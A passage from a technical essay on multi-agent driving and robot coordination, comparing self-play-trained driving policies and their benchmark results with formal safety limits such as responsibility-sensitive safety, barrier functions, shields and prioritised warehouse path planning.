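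This is good evidence that some coordination failures come from too little training. A developer who stopped at 10¹⁰ transitions might have concluded that self-play cannot teach cars to merge. The agents in Yamaguchi's crowded grids trained for at most 1,500 episodes and might have done better with more training. But all 100 trials tested the same policy, so they don't show whether a second policy, trained from scratch, would merge equally well.

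### Benchmark scores and who assigned fault

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. In each, the policy drives one vehicle and the benchmark controls the others.

| Benchmark | Typical test | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three route sets) | 1–3 km through a simulated town, with staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
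| nuPlan | a few seconds in a scene from recorded city traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 8 seconds in a scene from Waymo's recordings | 99.16 | 94.3 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 but measure different things. Waymax has no overall score, so the Gigaflow team devised one from progress, collisions and departures from the road. The underlying rates also favour Gigaflow. It collided in 0.43 per cent of Waymax scenarios, compared with 4.59 per cent for the best earlier policy.

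In nuPlan the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The Gigaflow team reviewed them and attributed nine to sensor noise or faulty starting positions, such as another road user appearing inside the car. Four involved pedestrians who followed a recorded path and walked into the vehicle, and two involved other vehicles that ran a red light. By this account, none was the policy's fault. However, the policy scored 98.4 out of 100 on nuPlan's automatic check for at-fault collisions, so the check must have counted some of them as the policy's fault.

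The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The team judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision in five of them. It attributed 55.6 per cent to unavoidable behaviour by the benchmark's vehicles and 41.7 per cent to scenes that began with a collision. Counting all 187 gives one collision in about 236 scenarios, and counting only the five gives one in about 8,800. The rate therefore depends heavily on who assigns fault, and here the developers judged their own policy. In their favour, they released videos of every reported infraction, and replaying the original human drives in Waymax also registers collisions in 0.61 per cent of scenarios. Real drivers are very unlikely to have crashed that often in eight-second clips, so many of these collisions are probably artefacts of the data.

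In both nuPlan and Waymax, the vehicles around the policy start where real ones did in the recorded scene, but a formula then sets their acceleration from their speed and the gap ahead. The scores therefore show that the policy can cope with real street layouts and noisy data, but not how people would react to it.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

In the longest test, 50 copies of the policy drove together, all in car-sized vehicles and set to a cautious style. On average, each car covered more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, before it hit anything or left the road. That implies an average speed of about 20 km/h, which is plausible for a city. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 km for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco.

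The comparison favours the policy. For the test, the team removed the random disturbances to vehicle motion, restored normal traffic lights and had the cars make decisions 15 times a second, up from about three in training. Each car also treated vehicles as slightly larger than they were, which left a safety margin. Most importantly, every other driver was a careful copy of the same policy. The failure rate therefore applies to a city with a single fleet and no other traffic, and it would not carry over to roads with mixed traffic, however many kilometres the test had covered.

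Large-scale testing also exposed software errors. As crashes became rarer, these errors caused a growing share of those that remained. Some cars "left the road" through gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide. Few people would think to look for such a fault in advance, and a short test would probably miss it. The team repeatedly watched recordings of the failures, fixed the errors and retrained.

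### A smaller attempt in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried the same approach at the University of Tartu, aiming to eventually run the policy on a real car in the city. They trained two network designs on a map with 436 km of Tartu's lanes. Neither design scored above 30 on any of the three CARLA route sets, where Gigaflow had scored 93, 99 and 92. The gap was much smaller on Waymax, where the better design scored 96.35 and Gigaflow scored 99.16.

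Scale may explain much of the difference. The two policies trained on the equivalent of 57 and 630 years of driving, against Gigaflow's 9,500, and had about a tenth as many parameters. But scale can't easily explain the way some of the cars ran red lights. The training penalty applied when a car touched a red stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars swerved into the oncoming lane and drove round it. Such swerves accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although its reward was very similar, as far as Sisask and colleagues could tell. A good test result therefore applies only to the trained policy that was tested, not to the method, and a retrained policy needs to be tested again.

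The Tartu team also tested the design that did better on Waymax in 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the car that gave way was the same as before in all but one encounter. In a test that counted only collisions, this policy would have scored perfectly despite ignoring the priority rule.

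A supporter of testing could fairly answer that a test exposed the problem, and that the developers can now correct the reward and train again. But Sisask and colleagues haven't found a general way for software to decide whether a car gave way properly at a line, and they judged these encounters by eye. Without such a method, the behaviour is as hard to test over millions of kilometres as it is to reward.

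In their data, drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although a random pair of cars would include such a driver only 19 per cent of the time. The other driver's weight made little difference. Training with reckless partners may teach a policy to be careful, but there are some collisions it still can't prevent.

### Richer traffic and camera images

Work in 2026 has extended self-play in two directions, one of which is more varied traffic. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) point out that Gigaflow's streets were all variants of a few synthetic maps and contained no construction zones, crashed vehicles or jaywalkers. Their simulator, built at the company Applied Intuition, adds these to real street maps and runs up to 2.8 million agent steps per second on eight graphics processors. They report that a single policy leads on both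 the nuPlan test, also used to evaluate Gigaflow, and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive scenes. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together with separate dynamics and rewards for each, whereas Gigaflow's pedestrians moved like very small cars.

The other direction is to train policies on camera input. Gigaflow's policy receives the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles, even those that a building would hide. A real car has to estimate these from its sensors, and rendering realistic images for billions of training steps takes too long.

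Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, separate learning to drive from learning to see. They first trained a policy by self-play over 2.4 billion km, which took 96 hours on 16 graphics processors. They then froze its decision-making layers and trained a vision network to supply them with input, using 1.83 million moments of recorded driving (about 51 hours), each available as both a camera image and a list of objects. The vision network learned to make the policy choose actions from the image with nearly the same probabilities as from the list. The system never copied the human driver's actions.

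Xiong and colleagues tested the camera-based policy in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs photorealistic scenes from recorded drives. It scored 0.490 out of 1, while the best earlier system scored 0.452 and the original policy, which used exact positions, scored 0.520. They had to calculate two components of the score differently because the policy outputs one action at a time instead of a planned path. They also acknowledge that training on plain boxes does not expose a policy to brake lights or hand signals.

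*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws a simple world of boxes from each car's viewpoint at 50,000 agent steps per second on one graphics processor. A "teacher" policy first learns by self-play from exact positions. A "student" that sees only the drawings then controls every car, and the teacher supplies the path it would have taken in each situation the student gets into, so the student learns to recover from its own mistakes. The researchers then adapt the student's vision to real photographs. The student scored 38.5 out of 100 on HUGSIM, and the best system trained on human driving in the paper's comparison scored 38.1.

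HUGSIM scores are not a reliable way to rank these two policies, because the two papers report conflicting results for the same older planners. UniAD is well ahead of LTF in one paper (32.7 to 23.7) and well behind it in the other (0.224 to 0.360). The results in the hardest scenes are more informative. Both self-play policies fell behind there, and Xiong and colleagues' policy scored 0.150 against 0.255 for the best earlier system. Other vehicles in these scenes may drive straight at the car, and training with random driving styles should have prepared the policies for that kind of behavior. Xiong and colleagues attribute their low score to caution, since their policy often failed to finish the route.

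A student that copies a teacher with access to exact positions may also learn to brake for a car the student cannot see. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running self-play directly on drawn camera views. Its policy trained for 50 billion agent steps, or about 35 million km, and learned to slow down where its view was blocked, as the robot at the blind corner needed to do. It drove almost as well as a version given exact positions, and better than that version on street layouts from Waymo's recordings. However, the images were simple drawings, and *TerraTransfer++* (2026) notes that such a policy needs a further stage of training before it can use a real camera.

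### Whether such policies drive on public roads

Companies have not made clear whether any vehicle on public roads runs a policy trained by multi-agent self-play. The published research does not describe such a vehicle. The Gigaflow study took place entirely in simulation, and Sisask and colleagues consider their policy's collision rate too high for real traffic.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, comes closest. Mobileye (2018) reported that it had used reinforcement learning to train the part of its autonomous fleet's software that proposes driving actions, though reinforcement learning need not involve self-play. More recently, the company has described a self-play framework, Artificial Community Intelligence, as the centre of its approach to driving policy. According to TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving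 Systems*, chief executive Amnon Shashua called the concept "fully productized", but that doesn't establish which cars use it. Mobileye's own robotaxi service should start in a US city in 2027, according to Pulse 2.0's *Mobileye To Establish Vertically Integrated Robotaxi Business In U.S. City In 2027*.

The lorry developer PlusAI uses self-play to generate difficult traffic for training its SuperDrive system, for example by ordering 60 per cent of the simulated drivers to change lanes at once. SuperDrive also draws on more than 7 million miles of human driving, according to PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The company does not identify any lorry on the road that runs the policy from this training.

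Neither company relies on the learned policy alone. In the fleet that Mobileye described in 2018, a separate system approved or rejected each proposed action. At PlusAI, a safety layer checks every candidate path for collisions before the lorry follows it.

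## The case for fixed safety limits around the learned policy

Supporters of fixed limits would rely on a separate checking component for safety, like those at Mobileye and PlusAI, rather than on training. Agents could learn freely how to merge, overtake or share an aisle, but only within a region where engineers have proved that no collision can happen under stated assumptions. This approach offers one of the four kinds of predictability, bounded behaviour.

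### Why a penalty for accidents is not enough

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that maximising expected reward cannot ensure safety, because expected reward is an average over many runs and a very rare event hardly changes it.

Their example is a car that learns to overtake. A run without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre went, while a run with an accident has a return of −r. If accidents have probability p, they contribute −pr to the expected return.

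Suppose a bold policy completes more overtakes than a cautious one, which raises its average reward by 0.1, but causes one extra accident per million runs. With a penalty of 1,000 per accident, the extra accidents lower that average by only 0.001, so training favours the bold policy. The penalty has to exceed 100,000 before the cautious policy scores higher. In general, a designer who wants an accident rate of at most p needs a penalty r far above 1/p.

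A penalty of that size makes the return extremely noisy, which is the content of the paper's Lemma 3. The variance of the return R is E[R²] − (E[R])². Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first term. The mean can be no larger in size than pr + (1 − p), so

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

When p is tiny and r is at least 1/p, the first term dominates and the variance grows as pr².

If the probability of an accident in a run is p = 10⁻⁹ and the penalty is r = 10¹⁰, accidents lower the expected return by 10, and the variance is about 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹. The standard deviation is then about 316,000, although the returns of accident-free runs differ by at most 2. A developer would need about 100 billion runs to estimate the mean return with a standard error of 1. On average, only one run in a billion would contain an accident to learn from.

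The lemma is correct, but it describes a learner that learns about danger only from rare, heavily penalized accidents. A simulator can make accidents common early in training. Gigaflow's cars, for instance, had far smaller penalties and still learned to drive for years between incidents, at least among careful copies of themselves. The lemma matters most for the final improvements, when training almost never produces an accident.

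### Learned desires and an unlearned planner

As a remedy, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the policy in two. The learned part outputs what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the road in steps of half a lane, and a label for each nearby vehicle. The label is "give way", "take way" or "offset", where "offset" means keeping clear of the other vehicle's path.

An ordinary planner, which involves no learning, then chooses the car's path for the next second as ten points 0.1 seconds apart. It looks for the path that best fits the desires, subject to hard constraints that no desire can override. The path may not leave the road or come close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time.

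For example, suppose the learned part labels another car "give way". The planner then adds a penalty unless its own car reaches the crossing point at least 0.5 seconds after the other one. If the other car arrives after 0.3 seconds and the planned path arrives after 0.5, the gap is 0.3 seconds too short, so the penalty is 0.3. Delaying arrival to 0.8 seconds removes it. If the learned part wrongly chooses "take way", the penalty favours arriving first, but the planner must still reject any path that comes too close to the other car. The mistake may cause a worse ride or a rude manoeuvre, but it shouldn't cause a crash as long as the prediction of the other car's motion is right.

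Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the design on a double merge, where cars arrive from two sides and some must cross to the other. The policy first learned to imitate human drivers, then improved through self-play, with two groups of agents taking turns to learn for ten rounds. The researchers broke each decision into small steps: whether to change lane, then whether to speed up, then a label for each vehicle in turn. This shortened the learning problem, since a whole merge lasts about 250 time steps but the labels need only 20 to 30.

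They published videos but no crash or success rates. They call the work a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software and data. It shows that engineers can build such a system, but not that the system is safer than one trained with penalties.

The planner also depends on a single predicted path for each vehicle. If another driver departs from that path, the constraint keeps the car away from the predicted path instead of the actual one. A year later, the same three researchers proposed a model that replaces the prediction with a limit on how badly other drivers might behave.

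### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their aim is a car that never *causes* an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They accept that no car can rule out every accident, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no escape if the cars beside it swerve into it.

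The model turns the legal duty of care into five rules. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating, and only then does it brake. The gap must cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

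d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response. The rear car guarantees braking of at least b_r and assumes that the front car will brake no harder than b_f.

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it starts braking, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 40 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following gaps.

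| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| as above | 40.4 m |
| response time of 1.5 s instead of 0.5 s | 73.4 m |
| rear car guarantees 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The situation becomes dangerous when the gap drops below *d_min*. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than *a* for *ρ* seconds. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least *b_r* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. It must not set off again while the gap is too short.

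The proof that this response prevents rear-end collisions uses induction. Each dangerous spell begins when the gap is only just sufficient, and the formula allows for the worst that can follow. The spell therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. The proof does not depend on how the car drives when the gap is safe, so a learned policy can drive the car then.

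Two cars that meet head-on in one lane must both brake, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. With the figures above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², that distance is about 131 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for both directions. It treats the two situations separately, assuming that a car stops fully before shifting between forward and reverse.

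In traffic, the car works out its response to every other vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works because the rules for following never require a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the scheme would break if a car also had to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

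### Barrier functions for machines without lanes

Drones have no lanes and can approach each other from any direction. Control barrier functions offer a more general way to keep them apart. The engineer chooses a function h of the state that is non-negative exactly where the system is safe. In the standard definition, which Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, also use, every safe state must have at least one available action that satisfies

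dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so the system cannot leave the safe set.

Suppose two drones must stay at least 2 metres apart. If d is the distance between them, a suitable function is h = d² − 4. Let α(h) = κh, with a rate limit κ of 1 per second. If the drones approach each other at a closing speed c, then dh/dt = −2dc, and the condition becomes

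c ≤ κ(d² − 4)/(2d).

At 10 metres apart, the drones may close at up to 96/20 = 4.8 m/s. At 4 metres the limit is 12/8 = 1.5 m/s, and at 2 metres it is zero. If they start 10 metres apart and always close at the maximum speed, they are still 2.96 metres apart after three seconds and never reach 2 metres. The limit applies to their combined closing speed, so they need some way to divide it between them.

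To enforce the limit, a filter replaces the learned policy's action with the closest one that satisfies the condition. At 10 metres, for example, the filter leaves a closing speed of 3 m/s unchanged but reduces 6 m/s to 4.8 m/s. Sideways motion doesn't count as closing, so the drones can still fly round each other. For most robots, each condition is linear in the action, so the filter only has to solve a small optimisation problem, which a computer can do in real time.

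The rate limit has to suit how quickly the drones can slow down. With κ = 2, the drones could close at 9.6 m/s when 10 metres apart, but their closing speed would then have to fall at about 10 m/s². With κ = 1, the figure is about 2.5 m/s². If the motors cannot slow the drones this quickly, h is not a valid barrier function for them. A drone's controls also change its acceleration rather than directly changing its speed, so in practice engineers use a "high-order" version of the condition that involves the second derivative of h.

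### How to build a shield from a rule

A shield can enforce rules about the order and timing of events, which a distance function cannot express. One such rule is "after the door opens, wait three seconds before entering". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how software can construct a shield from a formal rule.

The worked example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To reduce wear, the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds. The construction has five steps.

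1. The engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". Software translates it into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether the system has kept the rule so far. Here it has to remember how recently the valve moved.
2. The engineers write a coarse model of the surroundings. It must include everything the real surroundings might do, though it can leave out how likely each event is.
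3. The software combines the automaton and the model into a game between the controller, which sets the valve, and the environment, which determines the flow. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. The software works backwards. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state whatever the controller does. It repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region.
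5. In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region, whatever the environment does next.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add another 6. No engineer had to work out the 93-litre limit. The backward search also ensures that the shield acts early enough. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. The winning region excludes every state from which the car can no longer stop, so the shield intervenes while the car still can.

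A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can replace any unsafe action the learner chooses. A replacement shield also works with a policy that is already trained. If the shield is active during training, the policy may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself, so the operator has to keep the shield running after deployment.

The main obstacle is the size of the model. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), current methods can handle models with billions of states, but ten robots on a warehouse floor with 100 cells have more than 10¹⁹ possible arrangements. Engineers can shrink the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as a drone's destination, but they usually have to keep the positions of nearby robots.

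### Checking only the next step

Predictive shielding avoids this problem by checking states as they arise. In *MAMPS*, Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019) developed a version for groups of robots. It needs a backup policy, which in their experiments was to brake as hard as possible. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring all the robots to rest from it without a collision.

At every time step, the shield simulates each robot taking one learned action and then braking. If the next state is recoverable, the robots take their learned actions. Otherwise, the shield assigns the backup policy to the robots that would be unsafe and repeats the check, because a braking robot may get in another's way.

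In one example, the middle robot of three is about to hit an obstacle, so the shield makes it brake. The robot on the right would now run into the middle one, so the shield makes that robot brake too. The robot on the left carries on with its learned action. If repeated checks still find no safe combination, all the robots brake.

The proof is again by induction. The robots start at rest, which is a recoverable state. If the whole group brakes from any recoverable state, it reaches another recoverable state. The shield therefore always has at least one safe option, however bad the learned policy is. With 20 robots, its search for a safe combination of learned and backup actions takes at most about 20 rounds. It doesn't look for the best combination because there are over a million to check.

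Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulation with three or four robots and three or four obstacles, averaging the results over 500 episodes. With four of each, the learned policy alone kept a robot safe for a whole episode less than half the time, even though its reward penalized collisions. With the shield, every robot was safe in every episode.

The shield only slightly reduced how often groups of three robots reached their goals, but it greatly reduced how often groups of four did. Zhang and colleagues think the fourth robot caused more conflicts between robots and therefore more braking. A simpler shield that made the whole group brake whenever one robot was in danger was also perfectly safe, but in many cases its robots reached their goals only about a tenth as often.

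The guarantee assumes that the simulation predicts the robots' motion exactly, with no randomness. The check also uses the position and speed of every robot in the group, which a robot with only its own sensors would not have.

### Limits on averages

Constrained policy optimisation is a different way to give a learner limits. The designer assigns a cost to each violation and sets a budget δ. Training then raises the return as far as it can while keeping the expected total cost within the budget:

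E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ δ.

A barrier function or a shield instead requires h(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every step of every run. A budget on the average cost per trip allows any particular trip to end in a crash. For example, if each collision has a cost of 1, a policy that crashes on one trip in a thousand meets a budget of 0.001.

The method doesn't require the designer to guess the right penalty, but rare violations are still hard to measure. If the budget is 10⁻⁹ violations per run, a policy that just meets it will produce only about one violation in a billion runs, so the algorithm needs about that many runs to record even one.

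In their survey, Garg and colleagues credit shielding with safety guarantees in theory and in practice, but constrained multi-agent learning with guarantees in theory only. Constrained learning, unlike shielding, does not require a model of how the robots move. It is also a sensible way to limit things that an operator can tolerate in small amounts, such as energy use or noise.

### Barrier functions in simulated traffic

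Ahmad and colleagues combined barrier functions with multi-agent learning on two levels. A high-level policy learns which skill each car should use. A low-level policy learns to carry out that skill and chooses every action by solving an optimisation problem that includes the barrier conditions. The limits are therefore part of the policy during training, so the cars can learn to cooperate within them.

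The researchers trained this system in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on five kinds of road. A car succeeded if it reached its destination and failed if it crashed or left the road. The table compares one version of their method with the best of four methods without barrier functions.

| Road | Cars in training | With barrier functions | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 15 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
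| Intersection | 30 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Roundabout | 30 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Tollgate | 40 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Success was close to 100 per cent from the beginning of training at the merge, bottleneck and tollgate, as expected if the limits were mainly responsible. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the new method had an approximate model of how the cars move, while the other methods learned from reward alone. However, the other methods had over 2,000 hours of individual driving experience.

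Larger safety penalties did not consistently improve the other four methods in the bottleneck. When Ahmad and colleagues multiplied the penalties by 5 and then by 10, the success rate of independent learners rose from 0.09 to 0.58 and then fell to 0.18. The success rate of the best of the four fell from 0.75 to 0.72 and then to 0.66. None of the four came near 0.99.

When the cars kept their barrier conditions but picked skills at random, success in the bottleneck fell to 0.65, so limits alone were not enough for success either. It fell to 0.55 when the researchers instead randomly switched off the road-boundary conditions half the time.

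The paper includes a theorem that guarantees the method's safety, yet the success rates are slightly below 1. This may be because the theorem holds for a model of the car that was only approximate, and because a car can fail without breaking a safety limit. On narrower lanes, success at the intersection fell to 0.90. Some cars got stuck changing lanes and ran out of time, and others hit the edge of the road.

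### Whether limits make agents timid

A limit designed for the worst case also applies when nothing is wrong. If cars had to assume that the car ahead might stop instantly, the safe gap in the example would grow from 40 to 65 metres. At 20 m/s, a lane of 5-metre cars would then carry about 1,020 cars per hour instead of 1,590. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves warn that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic. Zhang and colleagues' group of four robots shows a similar loss.

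Better machines can have looser limits. In the table of safe gaps, a car that can guarantee braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 needs little more than half the distance. Limits also don't have to slow a group down once its members have learned to work within them. At the merge, cars with barrier functions averaged 165 time steps, against 669 for the fastest of the other methods, after dividing each method's time by its success rate. At the roundabout, however, one of the other methods was faster, at 333 steps against 403.

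Another option is to permit a small risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that calculate, for each action, the lowest probability of an accident still achievable over a set number of steps after it, and block the action if this probability exceeds a threshold ε. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that had to fly past buildings on a grid, where the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell.

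Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of collision. An absolute limit (ε = 0) made it too cautious, and it took a long detour round a building and earned a lower reward. A small tolerance (ε at 0.03 or 0.05) removed most of this problem. The drone flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them, and it learned faster and earned more than with no shield or with the strictest one.

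The tolerance applies to each decision, though, not to the whole flight. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which one action carries a 10 per cent risk each time and the shield allows a risk of 10 per cent. The shield can permit the action at every step, on the assumption that the agent will be careful from then on, but an agent that takes it four times in a row has a 34 per cent chance of an accident. An operator who wants a limit for the whole mission has to track the risks already taken, and the methods that do so are harder to compute and more conservative.

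Excessive caution is probably hardest to avoid in crowded spaces, where one agent's braking restricts the next agent and a group can end up safe but deadlocked.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Every limit also depends on a model of how others move, and the safety proof doesn't cover behaviour outside that model. Suppose the front car in the earlier example can brake at 10 m/s², but the rear car's following distance was calculated for 8. The front car then stops in 20 metres instead of 25. In the worst case, the rear car is 5 metres short of the room it needs to stop and hits the front car at 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h.

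Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee always depends on its model of the world. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision, but it cannot ensure that the drone's camera recognises an obstacle. Predictive shielding has a similar weakness because its simulation assumes that every robot will brake on command. A robot with faulty brakes, or a person on a pallet truck, would make the simulation unreliable.

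One response is to assume less, as in another of Könighofer and colleagues' examples, where the shield treats a second drone as an opponent actively trying to collide. Its guarantee holds for any move the model allows the second drone. The learning drone never broke the safety rule, and it learned its delivery task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed. But planning for an opponent everywhere would make agents timid again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues see this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and they want regulators to settle it by fixing values such as the hardest braking a driver must expect.

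The better response, in my view of the evidence's own terms, is that the assumptions are few and explicit.

An engineer can test how hard cars brake on dry and wet roads, and widen the gap if the assumed figure turns out to be too low. Allowing for 10 m/s² in the example adds only 5 metres to the gap. A policy trained by self-play also depends on assumptions about other drivers, but they are implicit in the training mixture and in millions of network weights, so nobody can look them up.

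Explicit assumptions also make some failures detectable. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield's guarantee ends once the surroundings do something that the model rules out. But such an event proves the model wrong, and an operator who logs it can correct the model, perhaps before anyone is hurt. This only works for events that the sensors register.

A limit also covers only what its designers specify. A rule about safe distances would not have corrected the Tartu cars, which ignored the give-way lines in staged encounters but never collided. Designers could express the missing priority rule in temporal logic, but they would then be specifying how the group should organise itself as well as which states it must avoid.

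## The case for prescribing roles, routes and rules

A warehouse operator usually owns the floor and every robot on it, so it can decide in advance where each robot goes and which ones give way. Advocates of prescribed structure think it should do so, and that learning should settle only what the specification leaves open, such as which of two idle robots fetches a shelf. The kind of predictability they want most is conformity, meaning that the robots keep to the lanes, roles and priorities the operator has described to its staff.

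If a rule settles which robot waits in an aisle, two robots cannot arrive there with incompatible habits. And because the robots don't have to learn the traffic plan, the designer doesn't have to find a reward that captures it. MIT's *New AI model could streamline operations in a robotic warehouse* describes a learned routing method, but notes that simpler, rule-based methods could be easier to implement and maintain in real warehouses.

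### How a central planner routes robots

A central planner divides the floor into cells and time into steps. At each step a robot stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (2023) gives the two usual rules for preventing collisions: two robots may not occupy the same cell at the same step, and two robots in neighbouring cells may not swap places.

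In prioritised planning, one of the simplest methods, the planner ranks the robots. The first robot gets its fastest route and reserves each cell on it for the step when it will be there. The second gets the fastest route that doesn't conflict with those reservations, and so on.

The narrow aisle in the earlier example has six cells, numbered 1 to 6 from west to east, and a side bay beside cell 4. Neither robot can back out of the aisle, and the eastbound robot has priority.

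| Step | Eastbound robot | Westbound robot, shortest route | Westbound robot, planned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | bay |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

If both robots took their shortest routes, they would have to swap cells 3 and 4 after step 2. The planner therefore sends the westbound robot into the bay, which delays it by two steps. The operator's preference for eastbound traffic, which was missing from the team's reward in the first version of this example, is now an input to the planner.

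The reverse order fails. If the westbound robot has priority, it passes cell 4 at step 2. The eastbound robot cannot reach the bay before step 4, so the planner finds no route for it. Prioritised planning can therefore miss a solution that exists.

The guarantee against collisions also holds only if the robots keep to the plan. If the westbound robot enters the bay one step late, it is still in cell 4 when the eastbound robot arrives. Real robots need a further rule, such as not entering a cell until the previous robot has reported leaving it, so that a late robot causes a delay rather than a crash.

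### Why computation grows with the fleet

Finding the best routes for a whole fleet is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Conflict-Based Search, a leading method that guarantees the best answer, plans each robot's route separately and then looks for a collision. When it finds one, it tries two alternatives, keeping one robot or the other out of the cell where they collide at that time step. Each alternative may contain another collision, so 20 collisions in a row can lead to about a million branches.

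Once the robots' priority order is set, prioritised planning needs only one route search per robot, but there are about 3.6 million possible orders for ten robots and about 7 × 10¹⁹⁸ for 120.

Planners save time by checking for collisions only a short way ahead. In *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses*, Li, Tinka and colleagues (2020) resolved only the collisions within a limited time window and planned again as new goals came in. Their method handled up to 1,000 simulated robots, which filled 38.9 per cent of the free cells.

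In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the warehouse automation company Symbotic, compared several planners in simulation, with one second of computing per plan. In the standard setting, each plan covered the next 20 steps, and the robots carried out the first five before the next plan. The table gives the average number of tasks each robot completed in 800 steps on a layout based on an Amazon warehouse.

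| Planner | 80 robots | 100 robots | 120 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-Based Search | 4.9 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Priority-Based Search, which builds up an order as it finds conflicts | 22.1 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Prioritised planning, best of five random orders | 30.9 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| Prioritised planning, best of five learned orders | 31.8 | 28.8 | 25.6 |

When a fleet using Priority-Based Search grew from 80 robots to 120, the number of tasks it completed fell from about 1,770 to about 400. The search ran out of time, and a crude repair step had to make its unfinished plans safe.

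The repair step goes through the robots in random order and makes any robot wait if its next move would cause a collision. This prevents collisions but can deadlock the robots, for example if several in a ring each want the next one's cell. Zheng and colleagues say such deadlocks were uncommon in their tests.

However, their planner relied heavily on repairs in crowded conditions. On a second layout, modelled on a Symbotic warehouse with far more obstacles, even the learned orders left at least one of 120 robots without a route in 97 per cent of planning steps, so safety depended largely on making robots wait.

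### What the learning decides

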